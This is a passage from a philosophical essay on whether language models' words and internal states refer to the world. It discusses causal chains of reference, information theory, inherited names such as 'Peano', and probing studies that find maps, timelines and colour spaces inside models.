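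But if the same octopus crawled up C's beach, it would pick out pandanus fruit just as confidently. The radio's matching is about colours because the camera responds to colours. In both cases, a new causal link determines which domain the words are matched to, and structure then pairs words with things in that domain. Søgaard's reply shows how a system trained on text could find the referents of words once it had some other contact with the world, but not that the system's states were about those things before then.

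### What the cable adds

The first octopus's cable runs between A's and B's islands. If a storm destroyed the coconut palms there, A would write about it, which would change the messages the first octopus receives but not the second's. The two pairs of islands have matched so far but can vary independently. The first octopus's states therefore carry information about coconuts but not about pandanus fruit. Ryder's theory gives the same answer, because coconuts explain the patterns in A and B's messages. So causal history can determine which islands an octopus's states are about, even though the two octopuses are identical inside.

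How much information about the world reaches the octopus depends on each link in between. Suppose that A reports that a spring is dry only when it is, the cable transmits the message without error, and a certain state occurs in the octopus only when it receives that message. Information survives perfect copying, according to Dretske's xerox principle, so the octopus's state carries the information that the spring is dry, even if the octopus doesn't know what a spring is.

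The telegraph is the most reliable part of this chain. Before the message is sent, A can misjudge the spring or write something A doesn't believe. Either possibility is enough to keep the message from carrying the information that the spring is dry, because Dretske's strict definition requires the message to make that certain.

### Fiction, mistakes and absent things

Williams points out that people often talk about things that are absent, past, future, possible, false, abstract or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. He sees this as a serious obstacle to grounding a text-trained model's states in information.

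These cases raise different problems. "We have run out of coconuts" is a good sign that no coconut is nearby, so it carries information about coconuts even though none are present. Such a sentence is a problem only for a theory that pairs single words with objects that are present. Talk of the future is harder, because "I'll pick coconuts tomorrow" carries information mainly about A's plans. With abstract subjects, the problem lies in Dretske's definition itself, under which no message can carry the information that 7 is prime, because this was already certain.

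The same string can be a report one day and part of a story another. The octopus can learn about bears from "A bear is outside the hut" only to the extent that it can distinguish reports from stories. It could learn to do this partly from the messages themselves, if B's stories open in a certain way and nobody follows them with a call for help. Mistakes are harder to filter out, because a sincere error looks just like a true report.

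Even true reports are selective. Bender and Koller point out that how often text mentions something may not match how often it occurs, and give four-legged dogs as an example. People rarely mention that a dog has four legs, so leg counts may come up mostly when a dog has three. A reader who judged how common three-legged dogs are by how often they are mentioned would overestimate their number. But whether a writer mentions three legs still depends on the dog, so the mention carries information about the dog.

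People who learn from testimony face the same gaps. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, imagines Papageno, who has grown up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. He knows the outside world only through other people's words. Lyre considers Papageno's situation essentially the same as a text-trained model's, and holds that both have an indirect causal grounding because the words came from people in direct contact with the world.

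If fiction and error prevented the octopus from having states about coconuts, they would also prevent Papageno from having thoughts about them, which is hard to believe. Ordinary readers are a weaker comparison, because someone who reads about an ancient battle has usually seen a horse. Unlike the octopus, Papageno can telephone someone and ask whether a story is true, but that only gives him more testimony. The comparison therefore counts strongly against demanding certainty at every link in the causal chain, but it doesn't explain why Papageno's thoughts are about coconuts and not about the word "coconut".

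### Why the most information always favours the text

This is the distality problem again. The spring affects A's belief, the belief affects the message, and the message affects the octopus, whose state carries some information about each of them. Under Usher's rule, a state represents whichever of its causes it has the most mutual information with. That rule can never select the spring over the message.

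Suppose the spring is dry on half of all days, A's report is right 90 per cent of the time, and the octopus's state matches the report 95 per cent of the time. The errors are independent and equally likely in both directions.

| | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and message | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Message and octopus | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Spring and octopus | 86% | 0.42 bits |

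The octopus's state carries more information about the message than about the spring. This is an instance of a general result called the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be the state of the world, *T* the text and *M* the state of the model. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

I(*T*; *M*) = I(*W*; *M*) + I(*T*; *M* | *W*)

where I stands for mutual information. The last term is what the model's state reveals about the text to someone who already knows the state of the world. It can't be negative, so a model never carries more information about the world than about the text. In the example it is about 0.30 bits, because when A makes a mistake, the octopus usually follows the message.

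The equation holds because we can add up what the model reveals about the world and the text together in two ways, and both must give the same total. If we first count what it reveals about the text, the world adds nothing, since it reaches the model only through the text. If we first count what it reveals about the world, the text adds the last term in the equation.

The two sides can be equal if the last term is zero, as it would be if A never erred and always used the same words. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting wording, spelling and style, much of which the events described don't determine, so such a model carries much more information about the text than about the events. The inequality doesn't apply if the world can also affect the model by another route. For example, an octopus that could feel rain falling on the sea might carry information about the spring that no message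 contained.

Comparing the share of uncertainty a state removes, instead of the amount, does not fully repair the rule. A can report a dry spring in thousands of ways, so a state that distinguishes only "dry" from "not dry" removes a tiny share of the uncertainty about the exact message, but may remove most of the uncertainty about the spring. This favours the spring over the message as a whole, but not over every property of the message. If the message determines the octopus's state, the state removes all the uncertainty about whether the message is one of those that produce that state.

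The original rule would also imply that nobody sees trees, because brain activity carries at least as much information about the image a tree forms on the retina as about the tree itself. Anyone who rejects the rule for vision can't rely on it to show that text-trained models represent only text.

### Reaching past the text

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, develops the comparison with light. Perception starts when an agent responds to a signal such as light, sound or airborne chemicals. Yetman argues that human text carries enough information about the world to be another such signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. He concludes that the models could connect symbols with the world using text alone, but he doesn't conclude that they perceive.

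This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that text blocks contact with the world just because it stands in between, since light stands in between too. But text also depends on a writer's beliefs and choices, which can go wrong in ways that light can't. Collins's reason for looking past the retina is that seeing helps animals deal with the world outside them. A theory of text-trained models needs a comparable reason for looking past the text.

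Millière and Buckner note that, on many theories, that reason is a state's function, meaning the job that a history of selection has given it. Next-token prediction plausibly gives some states the job of tracking grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to track that "keys" is plural. But that is a fact about the text, and next-token prediction doesn't seem suited to giving states jobs that concern anything beyond the text.

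Williams illustrates the difficulty with a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it succeeds by the standard of pretraining, which rewards probable text, because "Warsaw" is still what most people write.

A model that succeeds by predicting text could still contain states whose function is to represent the world. Williams imagines a model that has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then work out which mistakes that person would make. The first step would be meant to match the world, even though the model's output is meant to match the text. Whether real models work like this is an empirical question.

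Ryder's theory gives another reason to think the octopus's internal states may represent something outside the text. "The spring has dried up", "no water again" and "bring the cans, nothing is flowing" have little in common as strings. They lead the octopus to the same state because they tend to occur when the spring is dry. If a state represents the source that explains why its signs are correlated, the spring is a better candidate than the set of strings.

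But A's belief that the spring is dry also explains why those strings go together, and it is causally closer to the octopus than the spring is. The 2022 proof about entailment does not rule out this explanation, since it requires only that speakers say what they believe, whether or not it is true. With a single writer, it is hard to see why the spring should count as the source rather than the belief.

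The choice is easier with many writers. If twenty people visit the spring separately and all report that it is dry, the dry spring explains why their reports agree, and no single belief does. If all twenty copied the report from one person who never went there, that person's report explains the agreement, and the spring may be full. On a theory like Ryder's, a text-trained model could therefore represent the world on some subjects and what people say about it on others, depending on how many of the writers had independent contact with the thing they described.

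## The name "Peano" in a model's output: inherited reference as an anchor

It is hard to say whether the octopus's internal state is about the spring or about A's messages, but the word "spring" in those messages clearly refers to a spring, because A used it that way. If a text-trained model's words could inherit their reference from people's words, they might help settle what the internal structure behind them represents. Whether words can inherit reference in this way depends on how a word comes to refer to anything.

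### How a name keeps its bearer

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued against the older view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. On that view, "Aristotle" refers, for example, to whoever taught Alexander the Great and came from Stagira. But people can refer to Einstein even if all they believe about him is that he invented the atomic bomb, which he didn't. They can refer to Cicero even if all they know about him is that he was a Roman orator, which is true of many people.

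In Kripke's alternative, a name's history starts when someone names a thing, often in its presence, as parents name a baby. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each of them refers to the same thing as the person they learned it from. What a speaker refers to depends on this chain, even if the speaker has forgotten where the name came from.

On Kripke's account, someone who learns a name joins the chain only if they intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. He imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. When he then uses the name for his pet, it refers to the aardvark, even though he got it from people who used it for the emperor.

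Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to something else on an imaginary planet he described, because people in each place have always applied the word to the liquid around them. When chemists worked out that water is H₂O, they discovered something about the liquid and didn't change the word's meaning. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false.

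A name can also change its referent by accident as it passes from speaker to speaker. Gareth Evans's example, from 1973, is "Madagascar", which once named a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He intended to use it as they did, so on Kripke's picture it should still refer to that part of the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Once most of what people said about "Madagascar" came from dealings with the island, the name referred to the island.

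Rival targets appear even at the start of a chain, when something is first named. Someone who points at an animal and says "Let's call that a tiger" is pointing at something that is a tiger, a cat and a mammal, and that has a striped coat. All of these are part of what caused the remark. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what the speaker is naming the animal *as*. The usual answer is that the speaker must have a category in mind, such as a species of animal, which brings back a little of the description that Kripke wanted to do without. But the people who started the chain must have solved this problem somehow, and those who learn the word later don't have to solve it again.

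### Luke, the ants and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this picture to language models. They imagine a picnic where a trail of ants happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

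Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano before reading a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. His use of the name still refers to Peano, because its history traces back to Peano.

Suppose that a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the word forms in its training text have particular histories of use, which may be enough to determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and is mistaken about the person it leads to. Mandelkern and Linzen are replying to the sceptical objection that the model has only the forms of words, and that forms don't determine reference.

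Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model is connected to a speech community in the right way, and the main doubt is whether it can meet Kripke's condition about intentions. The required intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would be referring to Gödel. It also can't be an explicit thought about one's community, because small children use names successfully without such thoughts. The remaining option is an implicit intention to use the word as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one.

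A model also learns from many communities at once. In their 2023 preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen accepted that this might make the reference of its words quite indeterminate, though they thought the same was true of people to a lesser extent.

Their final example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to exchange messages, and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. It seems natural to say he has referred to Peano. Like Papageno, who knows the world only from other people's words, Izzy shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But both are people, who can intend to use a word as others do, so neither shows that a system without intentions could refer.

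### Copying, recombining and coining names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first try to explain how names in a model's output could refer without assuming that the model has intentions. Suppose a page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make a copy. They call this derivative reference, and it depends on a causal chain from the copied word back to a word that a person wrote.

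They say the same of a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each name it prints refers to someone, but any sentence the words happen to form means nothing, because the words came together by chance. But a program that swaps the names in a sentence for others can produce a meaningful sentence. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

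A grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, so a language model has to preserve more than grammar. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it preserves intelligibility. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the words in a model's new sentence can inherit their reference from the training text, and the sentence can inherit its coherence from the intelligibility of that text.

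This account covers only names that occur in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. In their harder case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

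Perhaps a person's intentions could make the new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Models that never had ratings can probably do the task well enough that their new names have an equal claim to refer.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
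- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- **The readers.** This is the most promising answer, but it is too generous. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word.

They conclude that new names are some evidence that models themselves have beliefs, desires and intentions. They have in mind interpretationism, the view that a system has these states if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well.

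The evidence that "Marion Starlight" refers doesn't seem strong, because GPT-4's description contains enough detail for a reader to work out who she is, as they would solve a riddle, whether or not the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that most of a model's words refer but its invented names don't. That would be enough for anchoring, which relies only on words the model got from people.

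### Whether the chain needs an intention

For Kripke, people keep a name's reference constant by intending to use it as others have. Koch proposes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them. This substitute is reasonable if the intention is meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, since pretraining penalises a model for using "Napoleon" in ways that its training text doesn't.

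Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, objects to the alternative and defends the causal account for names and words for kinds.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, but denies that chains of reference explain why. In his view, pretraining uses people's posts only as data about which sequences of words are probable, much as someone can count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy while ignoring what the philosophers were saying. He appeals instead to the intentions of ChatGPT's designers. A thermostat that reads "70.3 F" displays a truth because its makers designed it to, and ChatGPT's designers likewise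 built it to give true and relevant answers.

Wheeler bases his account of training partly on ChatGPT's own answers, which he treats as summaries of public documentation. Koch could accept their description of a system that learns how probable tokens are. But the comparison with counting words leaves out that a model also produces them. It writes "Einstein" in an answer because people wrote "Einstein" in their posts, whereas a count of "and" is only a number. The designers' intentions also seem to depend on the reference that those intentions are supposed to explain. Designers who want true answers about Einstein haven't given the name a referent themselves, so they rely on it already referring to him.

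Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws on Evans's later view that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing or deal with it directly, and they add to this information, while consumers only use it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, but Grindrod thinks the account can work without this condition.

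Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory of language, in which people keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. A new use gets its meaning from this lineage of earlier uses, whatever the speaker has in mind. A model's words have such a lineage, unlike the ants' trail, because training made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used those words.

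Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. They argue that words have no meaning on a particular occasion unless the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have none. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. The intention can be implicit. Sita associates two concepts with the word, and one of them led her to speak.

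They argue that a model has nothing comparable, because software turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. But this is true only of the vector that enters the network. Grindrod explains that each later layer adjusts it according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of the language model BERT in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. So a model can have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these affect what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections between internal representations and behaviour, which makes it harder to deny that a model has such intentions. They can still say that the model's states concern only tokens, but whether this is so is the question in dispute.

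Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had written the same strings, the resulting model would plausibly be identical to one trained on English, like the octopuses listening to the two pairs of islands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to the intelligibility of their training text. But English\* is as intelligible to its speakers as English is to us, so the example changes only what the text means. A photocopier would make the same marks from a page of English\*, and the copy would mean whatever the original meant. Inherited reference depends on where words come from, so the copier or model doesn't need to detect any difference.

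### Names, colours and words like "here"

Even if a model's names refer, many of its other words may not. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that the causal story may fit names and words for natural kinds, but doubt that it extends much further. It is hard to say what object "democracy" or "mathematics" could be traced back to. "Here" usually refers to where the speaker is, and a model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense.

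Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people refer, not words by themselves, and that people's ability to refer depends on how their minds organise the world. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, so Baggio and Murphy locate the difference in the reader's mental state. But a reader who mistook the trail for a message would be in the same mental state as Luke's reader, and would be wrong to think anyone had said anything.

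They also ask about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that spell English sentences by accident, and think it obvious that its words wouldn't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, since nobody had ever used those strings to refer to anything. The example supports the view that history matters, because such a model could be just as fluent as an ordinary one. Baggio and Murphy do want to be able to call a model's summary of research on electrons false. They suggest the summary is about electrons even though the model can't refer to them.

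Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the historical chain but finds it "too thin" as an account of reference. The chain can explain why "Paris" is connected with Paris, but not how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that a word refers through a profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and ways of correcting mistakes. Training turns the traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations inside the model. Profiles better describe what makes a name usable, but they can't replace the chain, because Luke's profile for "Peano" fits Gödel even though he is referring to Peano.

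Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions:

- Models learn only the forms of language, as Bender and Koller hold.
- Models also learn how the meanings of words are related, but their words don't refer. Søgaard assigns Baggio and Murphy to this group.
- Models' words refer because the models' internal structure resembles the structure of the world.
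- Models' words refer because they belong to chains of use. Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, and Koch are in this group.
- Only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer, a view Søgaard attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both structure and chains can give a model reference. He thinks chains are the more natural explanation for names, and structure for colours.

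His main objection to relying on chains alone is that a network can join one after learning very little. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a fluent one. Or suppose the data contains only one sentence about slamming doors, and two networks that started from different random weights both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates slamming with doors, while the other associates Benny with doors. The chain gives no reason to say the first network understands the sentence better.

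The networks' words in these examples may still refer, because Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But the examples show that a chain can't determine what a network's internal structure represents unless the network has a suitable structure. If it does, the chain might settle which of several matching things that structure is about.

### Words as anchors

An anchor is an element of a structure whose target is settled by something other than its place in the structure. Words could provide anchors because the first layer of a language model has a table with one vector for each token. If "Oslo" is a token, the network uses the same vector whenever "Oslo" occurs in a text. So the vectors have labels that people already use to refer to things. If the vectors inherit the reference of their labels, the vector for "Oslo" can stand only for Oslo, whereas in Newman's objection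 any element could stand for anything.

On the noughts and crosses board, two anchors are enough to settle which digit stands for which cell. If 2 stands for the top left corner, only two of the eight ways of matching the digits to the cells remain, and they are mirror images of each other. If 7 also stands for the middle of the top row, only one remains.

Anchors could also distinguish the grid network from the sum network, although information couldn't. The secretary of the first club used "2" as a name for a cell, and the players in the second club used it for a number. If the vectors inherit these uses, the two networks have different anchors even though they are identical.

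A map has more possible positions, but it doesn't need many more anchors. Suppose a network's internal structure gives the distances between all the cities on a flat map, and we hold the meaning of "distance" fixed. The distances alone don't determine where the cities are, because we could slide, turn or flip the whole map without changing them. Anchoring one city stops the map from sliding, and anchoring a second stops it from turning. We can then only flip it over the line through those two cities, and anchoring a third city that isn't on that line prevents this.

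For example, let B be 400 km east of A, and C 300 km north of A. A fourth city, D, is 500 km from A and 300 km from B, so it must be 300 km either north or south of B. In the first case it is 400 km from C, and in the second about 720 km. The distance from C settles where D is, and the same method works for every other city.

Anchors fix much less if we may reinterpret the relations as we like. Suppose neither Oslo nor Lima is anchored, and we match each with the other's vector. The network's distances no longer fit the real ones. But we can define the "gap" between two cities as the distance that would separate them if Oslo and Lima traded places. The network's distances fit these gaps exactly as well as they fitted the real distances before the swap. With a hundred cities and three anchors, we could match the other 97 in about 10¹⁵² ways and define a suitable relation for each, so the anchors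 fix only their own three cities.

To fix the rest, we have to anchor the relations, using words such as "north of" and "far from". Even anchoring all hundred cities wouldn't show whether the network's distances stand for kilometres or hours of travel, if the two always varied together.

Søgaard thinks Newman's objection doesn't apply to language models, partly because the measure of distance between their vectors is fixed. But fixing that measure doesn't settle which relation outside the network the distances represent, as with the grid and the sums. Søgaard adds that a world model, as he defines it, uses relations that people can interpret. This requirement excludes the gaps, but it doesn't decide between kilometres and hours of travel, because people can interpret both.

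Relation words are harder to anchor than names. Someone who explained "north of" by pointing from Rome towards Oslo would also be pointing from a warmer city towards a colder one, so the qua problem applies here too. A second difficulty is that, although "north" may have its own row in the table, the network might represent one city as north of another by the difference between the two cities' vectors, which has no row. In a well-known example that Grindrod describes, the vector for "man" differs from the vector for "woman" in roughly the same way as the vector for "king" differs from the vector for "queen".

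We could connect a difference of this kind with the word "north" by changing the difference and checking whether the network's answers about which city is farther north also change. If they did, the relation would have an anchor, but that anchor would depend on how the network uses the difference as well as on the word's history.

### From the word to the vector

The anchoring argument assumes that a vector inherits the reference of its word, but this doesn't follow automatically. When a photocopier copies a page with "Shakespeare" on it, the word on the copy refers to the poet, but no part of the machine represents him. A word has its reference as part of a public language, and a device can reproduce the word without having any state that is about the same thing. Grindrod accepts that models use words meaningfully but doubts that pretraining gives their internal states content of their own.

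The best reason to think that a vector can inherit a word's reference is an analogy with people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Lucy, who, like Luke, learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable page. She acquires a concept that she can combine with others and that later leads her to use the name. The concept is about Peano because she got it from a page about him. A model's state for "Peano" plays a similar role. Reading the name produces the state, which affects how the model processes the rest of the sentence and can lead the model to write the name again. A photocopier has no such state, because it processes names and smudges in the same way.

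But the vector might represent the word "Peano" rather than the person. A dictionary maker could keep a card labelled "Peano" that recorded only how the word is spelled, how often it occurs and which words usually follow it. That card would be about the word, and much of the information useful for predicting text is of this kind. So the distality problem returns, because a label alone doesn't show whether a vector is about the word or the person.

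Cases where names and people don't match up one to one can help show whether a state follows a name or a person. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are names for the same man. If a state occurs with both names but not with other people called Samuel, it follows the man more closely than either name. Many people share the name "Muhammad", and Hattiangadi and Schoubye use it to argue against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the information in its training data. Under that proposal, if the source for "Muhammad" were a famous boxer, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer.

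A row in the embedding table is the same for everyone who shares a name, so it can't distinguish between them. A later hidden state could, because it also depends on the surrounding words. Later states are therefore better candidates for representing particular people, although they have no labels of their own. The embedding rows are poor candidates, even though their labels are the clearest.

Many words don't have their own row in the embedding matrix. Baggio and Murphy report that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". If it splits a surname, neither piece refers to the person, and only a later state that combines the pieces could inherit the reference. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find that state, because the name's history doesn't show which state it is.

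### Features without a word

Some of the most interesting things researchers find inside networks have no word in the training data. Othello-GPT's move lists contain only the names of 60 squares. Those names might anchor reference to the squares, but the lists have no words for discs or for "mine" and "yours", the categories the best probes found. Inherited reference therefore can't settle whether the states those probes found represent discs on a board or numbers in a program's memory.

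A model trained on text may track patterns that nobody has named. A researcher who finds such a feature will usually look at the texts in which it is most active and give it a label. The label may be accurate, but it came after training, so it isn't part of the history that could have determined what the feature represents.

An unnamed feature might still get a target from its relations to features that have anchors, as D got its position from A, B and C. In 1871, for example, Dmitri Mendeleev described an unknown element that belonged below aluminium in his periodic table, and chemists found that element, gallium, four years later. Its neighbours had names, and relations such as differences in atomic weight were well understood, so its place in the table was enough to identify it. "Marion Starlight" may work the same way, because the description places the person among events that already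 have names.

This works only if the relations have anchors too and exactly one thing fits. Mendeleev later predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, and nothing fits those places. There might likewise be nothing that fits an unnamed feature, or two things might fit it equally well. If two things fit, causal history could settle which one the feature represents only by some route that doesn't depend on words.

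## City locations and colours: is the map of the world or of word use?

Researchers have found structures inside text-trained models that match the map of the world, the order of historical dates and the arrangement of colours. Lyre considers such world models the strongest argument that language models grasp meaning. But even if words anchor the elements of such a structure, so that one vector stands for Oslo and another for Lima, it is still unclear what the distance between the two vectors represents. It might represent the distance between the cities. It might also represent how similarly people use the two names, since they use the names of neighbouring cities in similar ways.

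Williams explains how a network's internal structure could represent word use even if it fits the world well. If word use has the same pattern as the world, a network that copies the pattern of word use will fit the world as a side effect. The structure could therefore represent either the places or colours themselves or the statistics of the words for them.

### Colours, cities and dates

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied 18 common English colour words. They used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples to place each word in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. They then put the words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", ran the sentences through three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), and compared the similarities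 among the words' patterns of activity with the similarities among the colours.

The fit was modest but better than chance. In these sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space, so the two agreed on about 62 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. When the researchers shuffled the colours at random, no significant fit remained.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They ran names through existing language models, including the Llama-2 family, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict a location or date from it. The table gives the share of the variation that the probes accounted for on names not used to fit them, where 1 is a perfect score.

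| What the probe predicts | Names | Smallest Llama-2 | Largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures' years of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

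Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could score highly even if the model contained no map. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers supplied, and place every city at the centre of its country. To test this, they fitted new probes, leaving out one country each time. For the largest model, the average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random placement would give 0.5. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself contains the geography.

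### What word counts can reproduce

We can run the same probes on static word vectors to find out how much of a map comes from word use alone. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, without any network processing the name. An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), compared three language models with static vectors on 3,527 cities. Barenholtz (2026) reports in *World Properties without World Models* that the language models did no better than the static vectors.

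Barenholtz repeated the test on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures. Besides ordinary word vectors, he used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish towns that share a name. The table covers the names that have an article vector.

| What the probe reads | Fit for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | Fit for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
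| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors did about as well as Llama-2 on dates and as Pythia on coordinates. They had one advantage, because Barenholtz matched each name to its article for the probe, whereas a language model has to infer the match from the name.

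Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognise. The vectors for names of eastern places are close to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for American universities. Together these words help to show roughly where a place is, though none of them gives a coordinate.

Llama-2's higher scores come mostly from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on the full list, higher than any of the models. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every set of vectors and every model did worse than always guessing that continent's average position.

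But the language model seems to contain some geography that static vectors lack. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activity everything a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to the rest. Its predictions still correlated with the true positions of places within a country, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining correlation could reflect a finer map, or word associations that static vectors miss because they ignore word order and context. Barenholtz concludes that a probe's success can't show which.

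The results for colour are similar. Abdou and colleagues also tested static vectors, which had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the colour space, almost the same as BERT's 0.24. On a second measure, based on a linear map from words to colours, the static vectors scored 0.72, BERT 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78.

Counts of how often words occur together don't explain everything a language model learns about them. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on speech to children, with one token for a thing in the surroundings and another for the spoken word. Early in training, a model's progress in connecting the two tokens depended on how often they occurred together, but later progress did not follow these counts.

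### Why counting words produces a map

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain mathematically why word counts produce circles, timelines and maps. Methods for building static vectors start with a score for how strongly each pair of words is associated. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often. These methods then assign each word a vector so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the products gives roughly the pair's score.

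Take the four seasons, and suppose that each scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Two numbers for each season reproduce all the scores:

| Season | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 |

For example, for spring and autumn we get 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. If we plot the four seasons using these numbers as coordinates, they lie on a circle in the order of the year, although we supplied only the scores.

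Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the association between two words depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name, then the main dimensions of the word vectors are slow waves across the calendar, the timeline or the map. A linear probe can add these waves together to recover a date or a position. Real text nearly meets this condition, and the activity of language models closely matches the predicted shapes.

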